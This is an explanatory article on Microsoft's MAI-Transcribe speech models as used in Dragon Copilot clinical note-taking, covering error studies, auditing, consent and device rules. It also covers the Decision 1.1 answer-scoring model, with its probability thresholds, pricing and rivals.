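Some patients switch languages in the middle of a sentence, particularly when they know a medical word in only one language. A patient might say, "Me duele the chest when I climb stairs." A system that settles on Spanish at the start may transcribe "the chest" as Spanish words that sound similar. MAI-Transcribe-2 detects the language automatically and, according to its launch post, handles common mixtures such as Spanish with English and Hindi with English. DoNews also lists Chinese with English.

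FLEURS doesn't test this, because each of its recordings is in a single language. The July test covered multilingual recordings, but that could mean visits in different languages, visits that each mix several languages, or both.

Correctly transcribed words can also be ambiguous for the model that writes the note. For example, "once" means "one time" in English and "eleven" in Spanish. The two words sound different, but the transcript has only the spelling. The sample output labels the language of each phrase, which helps when a whole phrase is in one language, but much less when the speaker switches languages partway through.

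A clinic should also check that Dragon Copilot can write notes from visits in the relevant language. The whitepaper distinguishes transcription from note writing, and the product may not support notes for every language the transcription model recognises.

### Lists of drug names

Drug names are hard to transcribe because they are rare in ordinary speech and some sound alike. For example, hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, sounds like hydroxyzine, which relieves itching and anxiety. *Keyword biasing* lets a developer give the model a list of terms to expect, which makes it more likely to choose one of them when the sound is unclear.

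Suppose the model gives "hydroxyzine" a score of 50 and "hydralazine" a score of 40, and being on the list doubles a word's score. If only "hydralazine" is on the list, its score rises to 80 and the model chooses it. This corrects the transcript if the patient takes hydralazine but introduces an error if the patient takes hydroxyzine. If both drugs are on the list, the scores become 100 and 80, so the model still chooses "hydroxyzine". These numbers are only illustrative, because Microsoft AI's card doesn't explain how strongly its lists affect the result.

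A list of the patient's current medicines could therefore work better than a list of every drug in the hospital, at least for confusing pairs like this one. It would help less with a new prescription. A long general list with extra weight for the patient's own drugs may work best, if the software allows it. Microsoft advises developers to use keyword lists for clinical notes, but it hasn't said which lists Dragon Copilot uses.

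The streaming version of MAI-Transcribe-2 has no speaker labels, word-level time stamps or keyword lists, according to the product page. Developers who build their own clinical software could use it to show live text, then run the finished recording through the standard version for the note.

### MAI-Transcribe-2.5

On 3 December, Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2.5 in public preview. It covers 65 languages and costs $0.10 per hour of audio, the same as MAI-Transcribe-2. It accepts up to 10,000 keywords, and Microsoft suggests that healthcare organisations include their medication names. It transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds, but on a 20-minute visit this saves only a second or two, which a doctor would hardly notice.

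Its average word error rate on FLEURS is 4.5%, compared with 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2. The new average covers 64 languages and the old one 60, so part of the difference could come from the choice of languages. Microsoft left out Serbian because models write it in two alphabets, and a correct word in the other alphabet would count as an error.

The results for conversations are more relevant to a medical visit. The model ranks first on a test by the company DavidAI that uses unscripted conversations between native speakers in 21 languages. Microsoft also reports results for cpWER, a stricter form of word error rate that counts a word as wrong if the transcript assigns it to the wrong speaker. The scoring program joins everything each person said, matches the model's speaker labels to the real speakers in whichever way gives the fewest errors, and then counts the errors.

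Suppose the doctor and the patient each say 100 words, and the transcript has every word right but assigns ten of the patient's to the doctor. The ordinary word error rate is 0%. cpWER counts those ten words as missing from the patient's text and extra in the doctor's, which makes 20 errors in 200 words, or 10%. MAI-Transcribe-2.5 came first on this measure for Chinese meetings and second for English meetings, behind a model from Nvidia.

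Microsoft says the new version also makes 66% fewer speaker errors than MAI-Transcribe-2 in complex meetings. This could be its most useful improvement for visits with a relative or an interpreter in the room. A conversation between one doctor and one patient probably has fewer such errors to remove.

There is no sign yet that Dragon Copilot uses MAI-Transcribe-2.5. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention Dragon Copilot, and the model is still in preview. Microsoft could switch to it without much notice to doctors, since they choose the product, not the model behind it. A hospital that tests the accuracy of its transcripts should record the date and ask Microsoft which model version was running, because the results may not apply to the next version.

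## Checking an AI transcript and note for errors

A note from Dragon Copilot can contain a mistake because the transcription model transcribes the conversation incorrectly, or because the text model writes a wrong note from a correct transcript. A better transcription model can reduce only the first kind of mistake. Studies of *AI scribes*, products that draft notes from recorded visits, have found many of the second kind.

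### From the recording to the record

Suppose the man with swollen ankles tells his doctor that he has had no chest pain, that his left knee aches and that penicillin gives him a rash. The doctor lowers his amlodipine to 5 milligrams, says they may stop it in two weeks, and doesn't listen to his heart. The draft note could go wrong in these ways:

| In the room | Transcript | Draft note | Source of the error |
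|---|---|---|---|
| "I've had no chest pain" | "I've had chest pain" | Chest pain | Hearing |
| "Amlodipine, five milligrams" | "Amiloride, five milligrams" | Amiloride 5 mg | Hearing |
| "My left knee aches" | Correct | Right knee pain | Writing |
| "Penicillin gives me a rash" | Correct | No allergy listed | Writing |
| "We may stop it in two weeks" | Correct | Amlodipine stopped | Writing |
| No heart examination | Nothing about one | Heart sounds normal | Writing |

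A perfect transcript would fix the errors in the first two rows but not those in the other four. The text model is unlikely to catch the wrong drug from context, because doctors also prescribe amiloride for high blood pressure and 5 milligrams is a normal dose. If the doctor misspeaks, the note will be wrong even if both models work perfectly.

Once the doctor signs the note, the error can spread. A pharmacist may act on it, or another doctor may copy the medication list into a letter, which then looks like independent confirmation of the note.

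An AI scribe that produces a better transcript does not always produce a better note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha et al., 2025) rated transcripts and notes separately for six products. One product had an excellent transcript but only a good note, while two had good transcripts and excellent notes. All six products omitted some information.

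### How often notes contain errors

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent count in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recorded, simulated or scripted, with no real patients.

An AI model searched every note for possible errors and flagged 5,898 as important enough to review. Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample.

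One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not mishear anything, but 21.3% of its notes still had a confirmed error. The two products that processed audio had rates of 40.4% and 42.3%. They may also write notes differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much mishearing adds to the error rate.

These were the five largest groups of errors:

| Error | Findings | Example |
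|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A chemotherapy brand replaced an inaudible name |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The note had advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date |
| Invented examination | 42 | A telephone consultation produced examination findings |

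Some findings describe the same error, so the 618 findings represent an estimated 265 distinct errors. The scribes also had no access to patient records. A hospital system would normally supply the patient's name and the visit date. Excluding errors in those details, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The strictness of the review matters even more. In a sample of 115 notes, the original method found errors in 27.8%. When one of the same AI models instead looked for anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5%. So a hospital can't compare two suppliers' error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same rules to both.

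The unit of counting also matters, because a low error rate per item can still mean errors in many notes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, found 46 errors in 2,160 items, or about 2%, with a scribe that used video as well as audio. One of the errors was a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. If errors occurred at random at that rate, about a third of notes with 20 items would contain at least one.

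Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison that found invented content in 31% of the company's AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits, but they did not test any doctors' notes themselves.

In real clinics, some of these errors reach patients. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports cases collected by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". In another case, the summary included advice to continue Prozac that the doctor had never given. These cases don't show how often such errors occur.

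### Time saved and burnout

All the studies below used scribes from before November 2026, so none of them tests Dragon Copilot Transcribe.

The most relevant study is a randomised trial that ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from November 2024 to January 2025. It included DAX Copilot, one of the products Microsoft merged into Dragon Copilot. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians to DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The first three results below are differences from usual care, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

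| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Share of visits with the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |

Only Nabla clearly saved time. For a note that takes four and a half minutes, the interval for DAX Copilot runs from about 25 seconds saved to 16 seconds lost. But the two products' intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is faster than DAX Copilot. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the savings might be larger for someone who used one at every visit.

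The results for exhaustion and task load slightly favour DAX Copilot. These scores come from surveys, and physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

Physicians in both scribe groups reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common errors. The trial recorded one mild safety event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. That is reassuring, but nobody audited the notes, so the count would miss any error that no one noticed.

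Two other randomised trials also found benefits:

- UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, gave a scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves of 22. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a meaningful fall in burnout. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, which appears to describe the same trial, puts the time saved at 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes.
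- At Duke University, 160 clinicians tried two unnamed scribes in turn. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, found that burnout fell with both, but one saved about three minutes a day more than the other. There was no group without a scribe, so the trial is better evidence about the difference between the products than about the benefit of having one.

A much larger study compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes, including DAX Copilot, with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system per eight-hour day, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, doubts that such modest savings fully explain the lower burnout in earlier studies, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.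 Doctors may also benefit from having less to remember during a visit, or from looking at the patient instead of a screen.

Doctors can overestimate how much time an AI scribe saves them. In the pilot study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours of after-hours work each week, but software logs showed that frequent users spent only 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes. The study found no significant change in burnout.

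*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty, and the confidence interval for its combined estimate includes zero. A hospital should check whether its own clinicians save time before it counts on seeing more patients.

### Accents, languages and noisy rooms

An average error rate can look good even when results are poor for some patients. If 90% of patients have a word error rate of 4% and the other 10% have a rate of 12%, the average is 4.8%.

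*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites research arguing that scribe errors disproportionately affect people with non-native accents, speech or language disorders, or psychiatric conditions. Other risks it mentions are conversations that mix languages and doctors who have too many patients to catch every mistake. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also lists regional dialects as a risk and warns that microphone placement can affect results.

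In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians reported that the scribe confused speakers when several people attended a visit.

None of this work gives Dragon Copilot's error rates by accent, language or noise level, and the audit by Fox and colleagues covered only English. A clinic can get a first impression by having staff with different accents read the same scripted visit in its noisiest room and comparing the resulting drug names, doses and negations with the script.

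### How a doctor can check a note

Errors are easy to miss in fluent text, and omissions are the hardest to spot because there is nothing on the page to look wrong. A doctor could check a draft in this order:

1. **Remember before reading.** Think of the diagnosis, the changes in treatment and the warning signs the patient should watch for, then look for each in the note.
2. **Medicines, doses and allergies.** Compare every name, strength and frequency with the prescription or patient record. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one note halved a paracetamol dose by recording one tablet instead of two.
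3. **Negations.** Look for symptoms the patient denied and results that were negative, and make sure the "no" is still there.
4. **Left and right.** Check the side in the history, the examination and the plan, because the note may contradict itself.
5. **Who said what.** Check that family history belongs to the right relative and that a companion's remark doesn't appear as the patient's.
6. **Examination.** Delete any finding from an examination that didn't take place.
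7. **The plan.** Separate what the doctor has done, what the doctor has ordered and what the two only discussed. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as complete when the patient still had to book it.

If a detail is in doubt, the doctor should replay the recording. The transcript alone may repeat the error.

Checking a note for errors takes time. At UCLA, physicians with the AI scribe Nabla cut their writing time by 41 seconds per note and the control group cut theirs by 18, so the net saving was about 23 seconds. An extra half-minute of checking per note would cancel that saving. The notes may also be longer, as Wong (2026) reports in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*.

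A second AI model can help with part of the check. Fox and colleagues report that AI reviewers reliably tell notes with added or altered content from correct ones, but do little better than chance when something is missing. The first step in the list is therefore the least suitable to leave to software.

### How many notes a hospital should audit

A hospital needs its own audit because individual doctors see too few notes to notice a rare error. If serious errors occur in a share *p* of notes, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* notes is:

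1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a 1% error rate, an audit of 100 notes has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 notes.

| Share of notes with a serious error | Notes for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if reviewers catch every serious error in the notes they audit. If they catch only 80%, they need to audit 373 notes for a 1% error rate.

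The hospital could run the audit like this:

1. Define a serious error in advance, for example one that could change a patient's treatment.
2. Choose 300 visits at random, before anyone deletes the recordings. Volunteers' notes may be better than average.
3. Save both the AI draft and the note the doctor signed. The errors in the draft measure the product, and those left in the signed note measure the risk to patients.
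4. Have a clinician who wasn't at the visit compare both versions with the recording.
5. For each error, check the transcript to see whether it began with hearing or writing.

At half an hour per visit, the audit would take 150 hours. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) offers a simpler form of audit for routine use. It asked physicians to mark accidental omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and biased language in their own drafts. This takes less time, but physicians can miss the same things in the audit that they missed during the visit.

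If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 signed notes, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If they find three, the estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

The result is also weak evidence about small groups of patients. If one visit in ten involves an interpreter, a sample of 300 contains about 30 such visits. Even if none of those 30 has a serious error, the true rate for that group could be nearly 10%. The hospital would have to sample more of those visits separately.

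It should repeat the audit when Microsoft changes a model, but 300 notes are too few to detect a small improvement or decline. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 notes from before the change and 2,300 from after it. Also tracking common, less serious errors is more practical for routine monitoring.

### Consent to recording

In England, doctors can rely on implied rather than explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. They must tell the patient at the start of the session and respect a refusal. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported these rules in April.

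The doctor must also check every note before it enters the record. The organisation may then delete the recording and transcript, or keep them if it needs them to monitor accuracy. A hospital that plans an audit should first decide whether to keep them, and tell patients what it has decided.

The United States has no single rule for recording medical visits. Federal wiretap law generally allows a participant to record a conversation, but California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. In those states, a patient's wife who joins the conversation would have to agree too. Asking everyone in the room for consent is the simplest policy for a hospital that operates in more than one state.

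### When a scribe counts as a medical device

In Great Britain, whether an AI scribe is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. According to *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published on 29 July 2026, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a visit, drafts letters or matches spoken terms to clinical codes, and a clinician reviews the result.

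The tool becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval. Even a simple summarising tool counts as a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

Dragon Copilot's ability to pick up orders from a conversation probably counts as administrative if it only lists what the doctor said and the doctor confirms each order. A later feature that recommended a test could change that. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, therefore asks hospitals to review new functions as well as the original product.

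The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because companies market them differently. The rules may also change, because MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a new framework in September.

US law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device, so a scribe that only documents a visit is probably not a device. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment may be one. Fox and colleagues report that in August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's approach to generative AI in medical devices was still a discussion paper open for public comment.

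## Choosing between fixed answers with Decision 1.1

A developer gives Decision 1.1 some content, a question and a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. These probabilities are for a program to use, whereas Microsoft's image, voice and transcription models produce something for a person to look at, listen to or read.

Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a customer who writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription." Software has to send the message to billing, technical support or account management before anyone replies. An agent may have to make hundreds of small choices like this in one workflow.

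A text model could do the job by writing something like "This looks like a billing problem", one token at a time, and the software would then search the sentence for the name of a team. The search fails if the model writes "the payments people" instead. Asking for a one-word answer fixes most of that, but the word "billing" doesn't show whether the choice was easy or close. Asking the model to add its confidence doesn't help much. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* that a model that writes "90% confident" isn't necessarily right nine times out of ten.

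A decision model scores all the options at once and writes no text. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) compares a decision model with a text model on a complaint about failed payouts. The text model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, described the customer as "Frustrated". Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, chose the same answer but gave it a probability of only 66%. A program can use that number to treat the answer as uncertain.

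### From scores to probabilities

Microsoft calls its method "single-pass decision scoring", according to Srivastava (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*. The network processes the request once, while a text model has to run again for every token it writes. For Decision 1.1, Microsoft also built its own inference engine, the software that runs the model. The steps below are the usual method for this kind of model, and Microsoft's may differ in the details:

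1. The software combines the content, the question and the options into one input.
2. The network processes that input in a single pass.
3. The network computes a score for each option. One way is to label the options A, B and C and read off how strongly the network favours each letter as the next token. Another is to train a small extra layer that outputs the scores directly.
4. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

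For *n* options with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the softmax formula is:

probability of option *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the network gives billing a score of 5 for the message about the double charge, account management 2 and technical support 1:

| Option | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
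| Account management | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| Technical support | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

Softmax uses only the differences between the scores. Scores of −3, −6 and −7 would therefore give the same probabilities, even though they might mean that none of the options fits.

During training, the usual penalty for each example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The penalty here is 0.07 if billing is right and 3.1 if account management is right. Because confident mistakes get a much larger penalty, training pushes the model to give high probabilities only when it is usually right.

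### Two borrowed base models

Microsoft made Decision 1.1 by post-training Google's Gemma 4 26B A4 to score answers instead of writing them. It made the October version, Decision-1, the same way from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Gemma 4 26B A4 has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion per token, while the Qwen model has 9 billion. Decision 1.1 therefore has nearly three times as many parameters as Decision-1 but does less computing per token, which is probably one reason Microsoft found it faster.

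According to *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (박, 2026), Microsoft used public datasets and its own synthetic data for Decision-1, and no customer data. This applies only to the post-training, since Alibaba chose the base model's original training data.

In October, Srivastava, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company would soon rebuild the model on other base models, including its own MAI models and OpenAI's. Less than six weeks later, Microsoft released a version built on a Google model. A later version could still use one of the bases Srivastava named, and an MAI base would let Microsoft vouch for all of the training data.

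### The kinds of question

Microsoft's decision models can answer several kinds of question about the same content:

| Kind | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the customer asking for a refund? | Probability of "yes" |
| One of several | Which team should handle this? | One option, with a probability for each |
| Every option that applies | Which problems does the customer mention? | Any number of options |
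| Rating | How serious is the problem? | A position on a scale |
| Grading against a rubric | Does the reply mention the delivery charge? | A pass or a grade for each criterion |
| Question about an image | Does the photograph show a dent? | Any of the above |

Picking one option and picking every option that applies require different calculations. Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice and now I can't log in." With softmax, the probabilities must add up to 100%, so billing and account management might each get about half, which would look like uncertainty between the two. The usual solution is to treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question. Billing could then get 97% and account management 94%, because their probabilities no longer have to add up to 100%.

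A rating is an average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the scale is cosmetic (0), minor (1), major (2) and critical (3), and the model gives them 5%, 15%, 60% and 20%:

0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.95

The problem is therefore close to "major". But an average can hide how the probabilities are spread. A result of 1.5 could mean the problem lies between minor and major, or that the model gave half its probability to "cosmetic" and half to "critical". The second case needs a person's attention, so the software should also check the separate probabilities. Microsoft recommends using ratings to rank items or compare them with a threshold, not as absolute grades.

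Rubric grading splits a vague question such as "Is this a good reply?" into specific ones. A shop checking its voice agent's calls could ask whether the agent repeated the delivery date, mentioned the charge and waited for a "yes". Unlike a single grade, three separate results show which part went wrong.

Unlike Decision-1, which accepted only text, Decision 1.1 also accepts images. Microsoft suggests using it to send support requests to the right team based on a screenshot. The kettle shop could use it to check whether a customer's photograph shows a dented kettle before offering a replacement.

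### A request and its response

A program sends its question as structured data. The request below uses the Decision-1 format that 박 gives from Microsoft's documentation, reworded for the double charge. It adds a fourth option for messages that belong to none of the three teams.

```json
{
  "model": "decision-1.1",
  "state": "I was charged twice for my subscription.",
  "questions": {
    "team": {
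      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which team should handle this message?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "Charges, invoices and refunds",
        "technical_support": "Errors, bugs and outages",
        "account_management": "Login details and changes of plan",
        "other": "Anything that fits none of these teams"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "state" is the content to judge, and "criteria" lists the options with a short description of each. The "model" field holds the name the developer gave the model when setting it up in Foundry. Here is what the response might look like, with invented probabilities:

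```json
{
  "model": "decision-1.1",
  "answers": {
    "team": {
      "choice": "billing",
      "probabilities": {
        "billing": 0.934,
        "account_management": 0.047,
        "technical_support": 0.017,
        "other": 0.002
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Microsoft's real response also includes the number of tokens used, and its field names may differ slightly from these. The program reads "billing", checks whether 0.934 is high enough, and puts the message in the billing team's queue, without having to interpret a sentence.

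A request can contain several questions, so the company could also ask how serious the problem is and whether the customer has written before.

### When to act without a person

The right probability threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the software could refund the second charge by itself. A wrong refund costs the company $20, and having a person check the case costs $1. If the refund is right with probability *p*, the expected cost of acting without a check is (1 − *p*) × $20. That is $2 at 90%, $1 at 95% and 40 cents at 98%. The software should act alone only above 95% and pass all other cases to a person.

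The general rule is:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action)

| Action | Cost if wrong | Threshold with a $1 review |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message to a team | $4 | 75% |
| Refund a charge | $20 | 95% |
| Close an account | $500 | 99.8% |

A probability of 93.4% is therefore enough to send the message to billing, but it wouldn't be enough to pay a refund.

The rule assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 2% of refunds wrong, each review effectively costs $1.40, and the threshold falls to 93%.

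A yes-or-no question can have two thresholds. Suppose wrongly refusing a refund costs $10 because some customers leave. Refusing automatically is then cheaper than a review only if there is less than a 10% chance that the refund is due. The software can pay above 95%, refuse below 10% and send the cases in between to a person.

All of this depends on *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 96 of every 100 answers with a probability of 96% are correct. If only 90 are correct, the software still acts alone on those cases, at an expected cost of $2 each, when a review would have cost $1.

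Take 1,000 refund requests. The model gives 800 of them a probability above 95%, with an average of 98.5%, and the other 200 have an average of 70%. If those probabilities are accurate and reviewers make no mistakes, the costs are:

| Policy | Wrong actions | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Act on everything | 72 | 0 | $1,440 |
| Act alone above 95% | 12 | 200 | $440 |

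Now suppose the model is overconfident and only 93% of those 800 answers are right. The last policy then leads to 56 wrong actions and costs $1,320, more than reviewing everything. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found this kind of overconfidence in Jev, whose answers with probabilities of 60 to 70% were right only 44% of the time.

A company can check its threshold by running several hundred past messages with known answers through the model and counting how many answers above the threshold are right. Microsoft also advises developers to test thresholds on representative examples (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move*). Developers should repeat the test when they change versions, because Decision-1 and Decision 1.1 have different base models and 95% from one may not mean the same as 95% from the other.

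### What a decision costs

Microsoft charges only for input. The price depends on where it processes the data:

| Option | Price per million input tokens | A million decisions of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Global Standard | $0.042 | $21 |
| US Data Zone | $0.046 | $23 |
| EU Data Zone | $0.050 | $25 |
| Asia-Pacific Data Zone | $0.050 | $25 |

With Global Standard, Microsoft may process a request in any supported region worldwide. A data zone keeps processing within one area, which can matter for customer data. In *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, Nopanen (2026) chose Global Standard for test data but considers it a very different choice for real customer data.

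The instructions and option descriptions also count as input, so 500 tokens can be too low an estimate. In *What Is Jev?*, Karo (2026) measured a cost of $0.000126 for a four-question request to Jev, which has the same price per token as Decision 1.1. That equals 3,000 tokens per request, or $126 for a million requests.

Combining questions in one request saves money because the message is sent only once. Suppose a message has 400 tokens and each of three questions has 100. One combined request uses 700 tokens, while three separate requests use 1,500. For a million messages, the combined requests cost about $29 instead of $63.

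Mistakes usually cost far more than the model does. At these prices, one wrong $20 refund costs almost as much as a million short decisions. A company would easily earn back the cost of the extra tokens if longer descriptions or an extra question prevented even a few mistakes.

### What developers use it for

The simplest use is routing, as in the double-charge example. Sorting old messages works the same way. Microsoft's Xbox researchers used Decision-1 to sort more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback into themes they had defined beforehand, so the model couldn't suggest new ones.

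An agent can also use a decision model to choose a tool. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) describes an agent with three tools for getting information from Work IQ, Microsoft's service for giving AI access to a company's work data. The tools are called "fetch", "retrieve" and "ask". A decision model picks one before any of them runs, so a simple question doesn't have to go through the slow "ask" tool.

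Decision 1.1 can also check an agent's next step. Microsoft suggests asking whether the agent has enough information to continue, needs to look something up or should hand the task to a person. Other examples from Microsoft's documentation, cited by Nopanen, are asking whether an action would affect live company data and whether a document contains a *prompt injection*, text planted to make an AI system follow someone else's instructions. These checks can be wrong, so a refund tool still needs a fixed upper limit on refunds.

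Speed matters when an agent makes many decisions in a row. In Srivastava's example, an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 steps delays the result by two seconds. A caller to the kettle shop's voice agent would notice a two-second delay.

Decision models can also judge other models' answers. Microsoft offers Decision 1.1 for this in Foundry Evaluations, its tool for testing AI applications. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) explains how the older version does it. A developer asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent followed the company's policy. By default, the agent's answer passes only if the model gives "yes" a probability of at least 75%.

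An answer with a 70% probability of "yes" therefore fails, although the model rates it as more likely good than bad. This is one reason Kim and Qardahji warn that the probability is not the chance that the verdict is right. Lowering the threshold lets more good answers pass, but also more bad ones. A developer who must avoid bad answers should keep the threshold high and have a person review the answers just below it.

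Business users may not need to write code. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) introduces ready-made Yes/No, Choice and Score steps for Logic Apps, its service for automating office work. One step could check every incoming email for a refund request and move likely requests to the right queue. These steps use Decision-1, so results for the newer Decision 1.1 don't apply to them.

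Developers can use Decision 1.1 through Foundry, OpenRouter or Vercel's AI Gateway. The last two offer many companies' models through one account, so developers can easily try Microsoft's model alongside a rival's.

### Jev, the model to beat

TypeSafe AI started the current wave of decision models when it launched Jev on 15 September 2026. Nearly 13% of the paying teams on Vercel's AI Gateway used it within 24 hours, according to Karo. Microsoft entered the market less than four weeks after Jev's launch. By mid-November TypeSafe was worth $7.5 billion, and its models were answering more than 1.5 billion queries a week on OpenRouter, as Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports.

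Microsoft charges the same price as TypeSafe and copied its request format, including "noul", TypeSafe's unusual name for a yes-or-no question. According to 박's comparison, a developer can move a request from Jev to Decision-1 by changing the address, the login details and the model name. This makes it easy for customers to switch between the two models in either direction.

The responses need more care because Jev returns a "confidence" value separate from the probability, and 박 did not find one in Microsoft's documentation for Decision-1. In a sample response in *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, Jev gives the technical team a probability of 84% but a confidence of 0.596.

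That number fits a common measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, which is 1 when one option is certain and 0 when all options are equally likely. By the same measure, probabilities of 96%, 2% and 2% would give a confidence of about 0.82. A developer who mistakenly applied the 95% refund threshold to "confidence" would needlessly send that case to a person.

TypeSafe has disclosed less than Microsoft about how it built its model, Jev. Microsoft names its base models, though it hasn't released the weights of Decision-1. In September, TypeSafe had published neither a model card nor weights, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). Hume sent Jev 10,000 requests to work out its design, and concluded that it reads the probabilities from inside a language model and processes the shared content only once for all the questions.

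OpenAI also has a rival to Decision 1.1, which Microsoft sells. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) explains how to ask GPT-6 Luna the same three basic kinds of question about text or images. OpenAI's format uses different field names, so switching to it takes more work.

### Mistakes in the set-up

A decision model has to choose from the options it receives, so a badly written list can produce a wrong answer even if the model works perfectly. The most common mistake is leaving out a "none of these" option.

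Suppose someone writes to the subscription company, "Are you hiring?" The scores might be 2 for account management and 0 for each of the other two teams. With only those three options, account management gets 79% and passes the 75% threshold for routing. If the developer adds an "other" option that scores 5, it gets 94% and account management gets 5%. Microsoft recommends including such an option for this reason.

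"Cannot tell" is different from "other". A message such as "Please help!" may well belong to one of the three teams, but it doesn't contain enough information to show which. The software could ask the customer for details when the answer is "cannot tell", and pass the message to a person when it is "other".

Overlapping options cause the opposite problem. If the list has both "billing" and "refunds", a message about a double charge could get 48% for each. Neither reaches the threshold, so a person has to review an easy case. Combining the two options solves this, as does describing which messages belong in each.

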